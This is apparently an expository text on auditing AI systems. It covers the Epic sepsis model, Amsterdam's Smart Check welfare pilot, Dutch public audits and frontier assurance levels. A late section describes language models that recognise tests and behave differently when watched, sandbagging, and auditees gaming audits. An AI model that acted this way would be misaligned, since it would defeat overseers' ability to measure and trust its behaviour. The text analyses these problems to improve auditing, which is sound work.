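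The paper's main example is conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An extension, Conformal Fairness, limits how differently the predictor may treat groups, and auditors check these limits on cases the developers held back. The paper also points to sequential methods that remain valid whenever someone looks at the data, and to AVOIR, a tool for checking fairness during use. Applied to the COMPAS data, AVOIR supported both ProPublica's and Northpointe's claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

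The fairness check requires the held-back cases to be exchangeable with the cases the developers used to calibrate the predictor, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. This assumption is weaker than independence, but a gradual change in the inputs still breaks it. An auditor therefore cannot rely on old held-back cases to check whether a service still meets a constraint after its users change.

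The paper leaves several other problems open. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure safety. People use the same model to plan lessons and to write software, so one overall rate of toxic answers may describe neither use. Auditors must decide which uses are reasonable enough to count, and any automatic filter that applies their decision adds its own errors. When people act on the outputs, it is hard to separate their intentions from the model's behaviour. Corrections to a live service are often too urgent to allow full retraining. The paper reports no trial of the whole scheme, so it is better evidence of what continuous auditing would need than of whether it works.

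### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

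Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found 0.63, as they wrote in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the results were:

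| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it identified, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so for most of the others, doctors got little useful information from the alert.

Epic's calculations may have been correct. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The researchers also used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after the clinician had intervened. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but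 Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had not calibrated the model for their own patients. Calibration might have helped, but a hospital buys a warning system to find patients whom its doctors would otherwise miss, and Epic's measure did not test whether the model could do that.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in August 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic said it had begun work in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have been the original reason for the new version.

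*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version of the model over 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each health system had first tuned the new version on its own past patients. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients.

| Version | Epic's AUC | AUC in the 2021 study | AUC at the four systems |
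|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | 0.83–0.86 | – | 0.82–0.92 |

The new version was better at every site, and Epic's figures for it were about right. But one system had to set the alert threshold at 14 to catch 60% of cases, and another had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could therefore miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts. Even at the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of patients with an alert developed sepsis. The figures also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because those patients became septic within the first hour, before a blood test the model depends on.

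Results also depend on whether one counts patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new version of the model had an AUC of 0.86 when counting each patient once, but 0.62 when counting every prediction. At the prediction level, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. The prediction-level result better reflects the experience of a nurse who has to answer every alert.

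Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The alerts may have led doctors to order more of the antibiotics and cultures that the study used to identify sepsis, making the model look more accurate. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four health systems, which suggests that any such effect was small. Ansari and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which treatment makes correct warnings look false. More than 100 health organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

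### Changes that call for a new audit

An audit result can stop being valid even if nobody changes the model, because of drift, a change over time in inputs, users or the system that alters performance. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the Epic model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, but the study did not measure accuracy. A jump in alerts therefore doesn't prove that the model has got worse, but it is a reason to label a new sample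 of cases and check.

Some changes do not show up in the inputs. If an employer redesigns its warehouse jobs, the kind of application that used to predict success may no longer do so, and counting alerts or applications will not reveal this. Some services also change by design because they keep learning from new cases. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) explains that regulation of medical technology traditionally assumes a fixed product, so approval before use is not enough for a model that adapts. It calls for regular audits and recalibration after release.

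Supplier updates are often the hardest changes to notice. To detect them, an auditee can send the same few hundred test cases to the service every day and compare the answers. If the answers suddenly differ by more than the usual random variation, something has changed, even if the supplier has announced nothing. This check does not measure current performance, because the test cases stay the same as the service's users change.

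| Change | Re-audit |
|---|---|
| The mix of inputs or users shifts | Label a fresh random sample and check the limit for each affected group |
| The same inputs now lead to different outcomes | Review the criteria and the alert threshold, then repeat the end-to-end test |
| The service keeps learning | Test saved versions at fixed intervals, and immediately if answers to the daily cases move beyond an agreed range |
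| A supplier updates a component | Test the new combination end to end, then run it silently beside the old one |
| The auditee adds a site, a language or a purpose | Start again there with a silent trial |

Re-auditing after every small correction would be so expensive that auditees might put off useful repairs. The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system only after a "substantial modification". Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. An auditor can similarly approve a range within which the service may change, provided the tests covered that range.

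Little is known about whether organisations keep up such checks. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found many recommendations about who should own a model and when to retire it, but limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do staged use properly with a model called Smart Check. Caseworkers in the city pick out suspicious welfare applications for investigation, which can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to make this first selection, with fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias.

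The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city measured bias by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because equalizing those shares would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports analysed the code, along with results that the city calculated for its journalists. Its article, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, says the city found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. The city also checked its caseworkers and found them biased in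 the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the rest. For applications that had not deserved investigation, they did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

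In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences.

| | Tests before the pilot | Pilot, according to the journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Almost equal after reweighting | More Dutch applicants wrongly flagged |
| Sex | Original model 14% more likely to wrongly flag men | 22% more likely to wrongly flag women |
| Detection | 20% more accurate than caseworkers | Barely different from caseworkers |
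| Number of investigations | Expected to fall | Rose |

Part of the decline may have occurred because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, the model flags 500, of which 400 (80%) are correct. If only 70 deserve it, the model flags 242, of which 56 (23%) are correct. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have prevented the excess investigations, but it has no similar explanation for the reversed bias.

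The city's own account, on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says the model appeared to work better than the old method and wrong flags decreased, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about the comparison group. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both descriptions could be partly right if staff only checked the model's labels, but people who have seen a label do not provide an independent comparison.

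A 22% higher rate of wrongful flags for women could also be "inconclusive". Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men. The rate for women would then be 14.6%, and chance could explain the difference of 2.6 percentage points because the margin of error would be 3.3 points. If the model had wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the difference would be 5.5 points with a margin of 4.4, and chance would be a poor explanation. At the 12% rate, the city would have needed about 5,200 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them at the pilot's pace would have taken about a year, which is how much longer the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to continue.

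The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. No pilot, however large, can provide that certainty. The city could have written a rule beforehand that set the largest acceptable difference between groups, the confidence required and the number of applications needed to reach it. It would then have known before the pilot that 1,600 applications might be too few.

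### Whether staged use experiments on the public

In March 2022, before any live use, Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their representatives, had asked the city to stop. It argued that the experiment infringed citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, also opposed trying the model on real people. Their objections have merit beyond Amsterdam, because the people in a pilot bear the risk of its errors while most of the benefit goes to the organisation and later users.

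Medical researchers answer this objection by obtaining informed consent. But someone who needs welfare to pay the rent is hardly free to refuse unless refusing leads to an ordinary review without delay or suspicion. Safeguards that apply after a decision may not persuade people either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

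An organisation can end a pilot, but it cannot always reverse the pilot's effects. Amsterdam switched the model off after a few months but could not undo a home visit or the weeks that a family had waited for money. Reversibility therefore depends on the individual decision, and a team can improve it by delaying irreversible steps, for example by having a recruiter read each application before the service sends a rejection.

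Amsterdam also left the decisions to staff. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff were trained not to trust the model too much. These steps protected applicants from an automatic refusal, but not from a needless investigation if the first employee accepted a mistaken flag. An auditor should compare how often staff reject the model's flags with how often those flags are wrong. If 77% of flags are wrong and staff reject 5% of all flags, human review offers little protection.

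Regulatory sandboxes add outside supervision, since the provider develops or tests a system under a plan agreed with a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the regulator can suspend the tests if it finds no effective way to reduce a significant risk. A provider that follows the plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to third parties. For many high-risk systems tested in real conditions outside a sandbox, the Act generally requires informed consent, a six-month limit that can be extended once, and outputs that people can reverse and disregard. These rules limit harm, but the regulator may know no more than the provider about how well the service works.

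Stopping a trial can also leave a biased process in place. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, sees this as choosing a biased process. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases. The Participation Council had always considered the old process discriminatory too, but did not accept that as a reason to test a new one on its members.

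The objection is hardest to answer when a team could have obtained the same evidence without affecting anyone. After correcting their model, the kidney researchers tested it on two new silent datasets. Amsterdam moved from reweighting to live use without a second silent run. Such a run on new applications could have revealed the excess of flags, and perhaps the reversed bias, before any investigator asked an applicant for bank statements.

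## What an audit of the developer's process can show

Staged use takes months, and some outcomes never become known. An auditor who has to report sooner can still examine how the developer built, tested and approved the service, since the records of that work should already exist. In Amsterdam, an auditor could have pointed out before the live pilot that the city had no plan for a second silent run.

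*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) argues that a workable audit has to combine a process audit with tests of the system's outputs, although researchers who study process seldom talk to those who study outputs.

### From labelling rules to incident logs

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) checks the central government's spending and operations. Its framework for auditing algorithms, published in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), has 24 questions on the model and its data alone. They include whether the developers kept training and test data apart, whether the data represent the intended use, and whether anyone monitors the outputs. For the customer service from the earlier examples, an auditor might ask the following.

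| Area | Would the control work if everyone followed it? | Did people follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data and labelling | Do two people label each item separately, and who settles disagreements? | Relabel a random sample and compare |
| Test plan | Does the team fix the questions and the grading before the test? | Compare the date and content of the plan with the test logs |
| Release threshold | Would the rule stop a version that is worse than the limit? | Match every release to a test result |
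| Approval | Can the approver refuse a release against the developers' wishes? | Look for refusals and exceptions, and read the reasons |
| Incidents | Who decides whether a complaint reveals a failure? | Follow some complaints from receipt to repair |
| Monitoring | What triggers an alarm, and who has to respond? | Pick past alarms and find out what happened next |
| Records | Could someone work out which version gave a particular answer? | Try it with several old answers |

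Developers' records are often too thin for an audit of their process. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that developers working on several projects at once tend to see documentation as slow and optional, and that few rules require it. The auditor ordinarily counts a missing test log as a deviation, as with missing documents in a financial audit.

### Testing one release rule

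Suppose the company behind the customer service has this rule:

> No version goes live unless experts judge at least 180 of 200 test answers correct and the head of quality signs the result.

To test the design, the auditor asks what the rule would let through if everyone obeyed it. A version that answers only 87% of questions correctly has a 12% chance of reaching 180. The rule doesn't limit retries, so if the developers may try five times, each time with fresh questions, the chance that at least one attempt passes is

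1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

Reusing the same 200 questions would be no better, because the developers could adjust the service to them. The auditor would recommend a limit on attempts and a set of questions that the developers never see.

To test whether the developer followed its process, the auditor starts from the servers' record of which versions ran, because a version that went live without approval would be missing from the list of approvals. Suppose 40 versions ran during the year, and the auditor finds a complete record for 36 of them, with at least 180 correct answers and a signature. Of the other four, two have no test record, one went live as an urgent repair with 174 correct answers, and one has a test result that belongs to a different version.

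That makes four deviations in 40 releases, or 10%. Because the auditor examined every release, this rate has no sampling error, and the auditor can report that the control did not operate as designed. But the rate does not measure how often the system gives wrong answers. The urgent repair may have been better than the version it replaced, and the 36 compliant versions may have done worse on customers' questions than on the company's.

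The auditor can also regrade some of the saved answers, or submit a deliberately damaged version of the system to see whether the test stops it. Unlike a signature, these checks can show whether the control catches faults.

### What the main schemes deliver

#### Internal audits

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed a procedure for a company's own auditors to use before a product's launch. Most of them worked at Google. The procedure has five stages:

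1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the intended use and the people it could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built what, interview those people and begin a list of possible failures.
3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the expected documents exist, including datasheets on the data and model cards, which describe a model's performance and intended use.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
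5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write the report.

One of the paper's invented cases is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. About 78% of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger, so the auditors might ask the company to use more varied pictures and let customers choose whether to use the automatic trigger. The other is a tool that screens for child abuse. Missed abuse could end in a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family, so the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

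The procedure therefore produces a decision and a file of documents that outside auditors can use later, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that engineers will want to know how close to equal the results for different groups must be, and they leave this open.

Internal auditors can see training data and intermediate models that outsiders rarely get. But they share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues admit. The procedure allows them to write missing documents themselves, in which case they review their own work. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies seldom publish the results.

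#### Three layers and a certificate

In 2023, Mökander and three colleagues proposed auditing large language models at three layers. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, including its release procedures. A model audit tests the model before release, and an application audit examines a product built on it, such as the customer service system. The results at each layer inform the audits at the others. For example, if the governance audit finds that the company changes its model without notice, the auditor of the customer service system knows to repeat the end-to-end test more often.

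Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 belongs mostly to the governance layer. The standard sets no accuracy threshold, so one certified company may release versions with 60% accuracy and another may release versions with 95%.

To show that certification improves performance, researchers would have to compare certified and uncertified developers on the same tasks, preferably before and after certification. Without the earlier measurement, a difference might only mean that well-run companies are more likely to seek a certificate.

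#### Separate marks for process and outcome

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging process and outcome side by side. Outside assessors interview people ranging from the organisation's leaders to those the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. For each aspect of development, they rate the process and the outcome separately as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. They then give the whole system one of four grades, one of which is reserved for cases where they had too little access.

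The outcome marks are less informative than they sound. One is for whether the system fits the organisation's way of working, and a reader cannot convert a top mark for that into an error rate.

The researchers tried the scheme on a company's tool for tagging documents, which was no longer in use, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They learned in interviews that leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the company was doing something with AI. One employee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool had no way to learn how it affected the people seeking homes.

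However, the pilots collected no data on outcomes, so they tried out only half of the scheme. Six experts also judged the scheme favourably, but they did so after a ten-minute presentation. Part of the funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance. Kim and colleagues present their findings as early evidence. They treat it as widely accepted that process shapes behaviour, and say that a rigorous test would need long-term studies across several fields.

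### What Dutch public auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit recommended concrete quality requirements for algorithms and continuous monitoring in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court developed one in consultation with government organisations and applied it to nine algorithms that agencies were using.

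The auditors used documents, interviews and their observations during the interviews to rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. One high remaining risk on an important point was enough to fail the audit.

| What the algorithm does | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matches number plates to addresses for traffic fines | Data exchange | Met the requirements |
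| Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Data exchange | Met the requirements |
| Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Met the requirements |
| Assesses firms' applications for COVID-19 support | Risk model | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Helps assess housing benefit | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Helps assess state pensions | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
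| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | Failed on several points |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Failed on several points |
| Forecasts where and when crime will occur | Learning algorithm | Failed on several points |

The Court picked algorithms it thought likely to have problems, so six failures out of nine is not an estimate of the failure rate across the government. Most of the nine were simple programs. The only two that resemble the AI services discussed here, the photo checker and the crime forecaster, both failed.

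These were failures of control, and the Court did not measure how often the algorithms were wrong. In several cases the agencies didn't know either. Some took the absence of error messages as a guarantee that the algorithm worked properly. The agency that paid COVID-19 support had not analysed the differences between applications and awards, so the Court could not tell whether the agency was granting and rejecting the right applications. Most of the organisations had not checked for bias.

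The office responsible for the photo checker had left development and maintenance to a supplier, without clear agreements about the algorithm, and could not verify that the algorithm still worked. The office replied that it had already resolved the finding on supplier control, that the supplier may not change the algorithm without its knowledge, and that nobody had complained (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022). The absence of complaints is weak evidence, because someone whose photo the algorithm rejects will probably just have another one taken.

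The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) is a survey in which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used, 167 of them experimental. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The government's public register listed only 5% of the systems. Because the organisations reported on themselves, the survey can show that they had not done an assessment, but not what an assessment would have found.

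#### The probation service's swapped formulas

A different Dutch body, the Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), found faults in the outputs themselves. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, examined four algorithms that probation organisations use to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime. The inspectors read policies and studies, interviewed staff, analysed data and checked the software.

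One of the algorithms, OXREC, had three software defects that had gone unnoticed since 2018. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the service had swapped the formulas for suspects and convicted people, had not properly counted drug use, and had left out serious psychological problems. The Inspectorate estimated from computer simulations that correct software would have put about 21% of cases in a different risk category, usually a higher one. The service uses OXREC in some 44,000 cases a year, so the defects could affect about 9,000 people annually.

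The simulations compared the faulty software with the intended formula, not with who went on to reoffend, so the DutchNews.nl report that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time" misstates what they measured. The intended formula came from old Swedish data and may have been wrong for many Dutch cases too. The Inspectorate did not examine how much the scores influenced the probation officers' advice or the courts.

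The service has stopped using the systems. Its director could not rule out that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

### From good process to good performance

The probation case shows how evidence about process complements evidence about outputs. The Inspectorate found no consistent policy for validating the algorithms, which explains how a fault could survive for seven years. An auditor who read only the paperwork could have reported that gap but would have had no reason to suspect swapped formulas. Finding those required comparing the software with the published formula, much as a financial auditor repeats a calculation to check it. A learned model usually has no such formula, but an auditor can still check that the version in use is the one the developers tested.

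The inspectors found no defects in the software of the other three algorithms, which assess sex offenders, although these had the same weak governance. Weak governance had made faults more likely to go unnoticed, but it did not make faults certain.

Finding that a release test is effective also doesn't show that few of the released versions are faulty. Suppose two companies' release tests both stop 80% of faulty versions and let every sound version through. At a careful company, 5 of every 100 versions tested are faulty, so it releases 95 sound versions and one faulty one, and about 1% of its releases are faulty. At a hasty company, 50 of every 100 are faulty, so it releases 50 sound versions and ten faulty ones, and about 17% of its releases are faulty.

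The auditor also wouldn't normally know the 80% figure. Submitting damaged versions gives some idea of it, but only for the kinds of damage the auditor thought of.

In Zhao and colleagues' calculation for self-driving cars, 90% prior confidence greatly reduced the road testing needed. A high maturity mark from a process audit could supply that confidence only if the mark could be turned into a probability. This would require records of how often systems with that mark later met their targets, which the two pilots by Kim and colleagues cannot provide.

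A process audit is most useful when the developer already has a performance figure, because the audit can check how the figure was produced but cannot supply one. Suppose the company reports that its current version answered 184 of 200 test questions correctly, or 92%. An outsider has little reason to believe this figure on its own, since the company might have picked the best of ten runs, or the developers might have seen the questions. If the auditor establishes that the company tested the version now in use, ran the test once on questions the developers had not seen, and had the answers graded independently, a reader can treat the 92% as a genuine measurement with a margin of error of about 4 points.

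### The charge of ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification". In Mökander's summary of the argument, auditors do examine possible fraud, but their main function is to produce comfort. Safety audits can also turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and makes accidents more likely by creating a false sense of security. The same objection to AI audits is that a developer can produce good paperwork for a poor system, and that the audit then protects the developer from criticism.

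The Dutch findings give this some support. The Court of Audit noted in 2024 that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. In 2022 it found that agencies too often pointed to general IT controls when auditors asked how they protected a particular algorithm. The probation service said in its training material that the algorithms should only support officers' judgement, but the Inspectorate found an internal podcast in which staff were told that their judgement without OXREC was no better than tossing a coin.

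Mökander replies that regular, open procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests, even if they cannot remove every risk. That is true, but trust is useful only if the system deserves it. A better reply is that the Dutch auditors gave little reassurance. Six of the nine algorithms failed their audit, and several agencies disputed the results. The Inspectorate found the podcast because it looked at what staff heard as well as at the official instructions.

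The criticism therefore applies most to audits that only review documents. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions in checklists and recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. An auditor can also choose a few controls and repeat the work behind them, as the inspectors did with the probation software. This takes more work than reading a policy, but it gives the developer a reason to keep accurate records.

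Publishing the reports would also help, and Kim and colleagues want researchers to study whether regular disclosure makes organisations more accountable. But one of their experts could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. Voluntary reports would then have the same gap as New York's published bias audits. The Court of Audit avoided this problem by choosing the nine algorithms itself.

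## What auditors can see and what their opinion can say

Auditors' access limits what they can truthfully conclude, and the auditee usually decides how much access they get. The Dutch inspectors could check the probation service's software and interview its staff, but an auditor who works for a software vendor may get no more than a login.

### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim it could support | What may stay hidden |
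|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box" access) | Send inputs and read the outputs | "Changing only the name changed 15% of decisions" | The error rate in use, and whether customers get the same version |
| Logs and documents | Sample real cases and compare records with rules | "Four of 40 releases lacked a valid test" | Anything nobody recorded |
| Model internals ("white-box" access) | Examine the parameters, switch off safeguards or train the model further | "Without its filters, the model wrote working attack code" | How the company uses the model, and what other models it has |
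| Staff and internal deployments | Ask people how they work, and examine systems that only employees use | "Managers released a version over the safety team's objection" | What staff do not know or agree to conceal |

One kind of access can't always replace another. Even complete access to the recruitment model would not reveal how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, because the model does not contain that information. Access to documents is of little use without access to people who can explain them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, says an auditor can get no more done with a million documents than with none.

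An auditor can also assess one system correctly but misjudge the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for auditing the leading developers, calls this an abstraction error. A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and a riskier research model that only its employees use. It may also protect the chatbot well but store its parameters so carelessly that a thief could copy the model and run it without filters.

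Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks, so auditors can work on company premises or on monitored devices, as advisers do when one firm considers buying another. Software can also let auditors run tests while both sides keep their secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in production.

### How an auditee can make a system look better

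A vendor that picks the test cases can leave out difficult ones, such as applications the service could not read. The auditor should instead draw the sample from the complete log, after checking the number of entries against an independent count, such as the number of applications on the vendor's invoices.

The vendor could also give the auditor a special version with stricter filters or more computing power. To detect this, the auditor can open an ordinary customer account and test the system through both accounts. Suppose the system answers 92% of 200 questions correctly through the auditor's account and 84% of another 200 through the ordinary one. The 8-point difference has a margin of error of 6.3 points, so chance is a poor explanation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar check, comparing statistical signatures of the model auditors tested and the model in use.

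Known test questions are another problem. If a model can answer 70% of new questions, but a quarter of the test questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right, its score will be

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 70% = 77.5%

Auditors can write new questions and have the developer agree not to view, keep or train on them. They can also add canaries to the test, which are pieces of text that appear nowhere else. If a later model can reproduce a canary, it was probably trained on the test.

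Finding a system that the auditee never mentions is harder. Auditors can compare the computing power a company has with the amount its known projects used, since a large unexplained remainder could have gone to an undisclosed training run. This comparison is technically difficult, and in less thorough audits they will probably have to trust the company's figures. Employees who can safely report concealment are another source of information.

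#### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Since 2025, researchers have reported that some models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some mention the possibility of a test in their written reasoning.

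In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported a related effect after giving models the same tasks but changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously, and reasoned at greater length and more critically, when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

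A small average effect hardly matters when an auditor is measuring common mistakes, but it could matter a great deal for rare, serious ones. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test conversations and never misbehaves in those. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 6,000 then say anything about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to

3 ÷ 6,000 = 1 in 2,000

If the model recognises every test, the trials set no limit at all. The auditor would not normally know the 80% figure either.

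Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations do not help people anticipate new problems. Auditors therefore need both invented tests and real cases, and they can make the invented ones harder to recognise by mixing them into ordinary traffic. With access to the model's internals, they can also look for signs that it is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. None of these checks fully solves the problem, and Steinhardt says the field does not know how to solve it.

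### Assurance levels for frontier developers

An auditor of the recruitment service at least knows what the service is supposed to do. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have no single task, and even their developers may not know the range of their abilities before testing. A single working cyberattack is enough to show that a model can write one, but a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. The reliability of a finding that a model cannot do something therefore depends on the testers' skill, time and tools.

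*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit's conclusion. The paper stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
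| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, logs, safety documents, interviews, and repeats of the company's own tests | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
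| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that they reproduced the company's tests and checked that the company followed its release rule. AAL-4 is meant for situations where the parties expect each other to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

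The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as already achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year. It also projected that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The paper acknowledges that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

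A reader cannot convert a level such as AAL-2 into a probability that the conclusion is right. The levels also combine how much of the company the auditor examined with how sure the auditor is. A few weeks of queries can make an auditor almost certain of a narrow fact, such as that a model wrote working attack code. A level is therefore informative only together with the exact claim it applies to.

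### Two opinions on the recruitment service

An opinion on an AI service needs at least eight limits, because readers will otherwise fill the gaps with assumptions.

| Limit | What a reader might assume without it |
|---|---|
| Version | The result also holds for last week's update |
| Configuration | The cut-off score makes no difference |
| Period | December's applicants resemble those of the spring |
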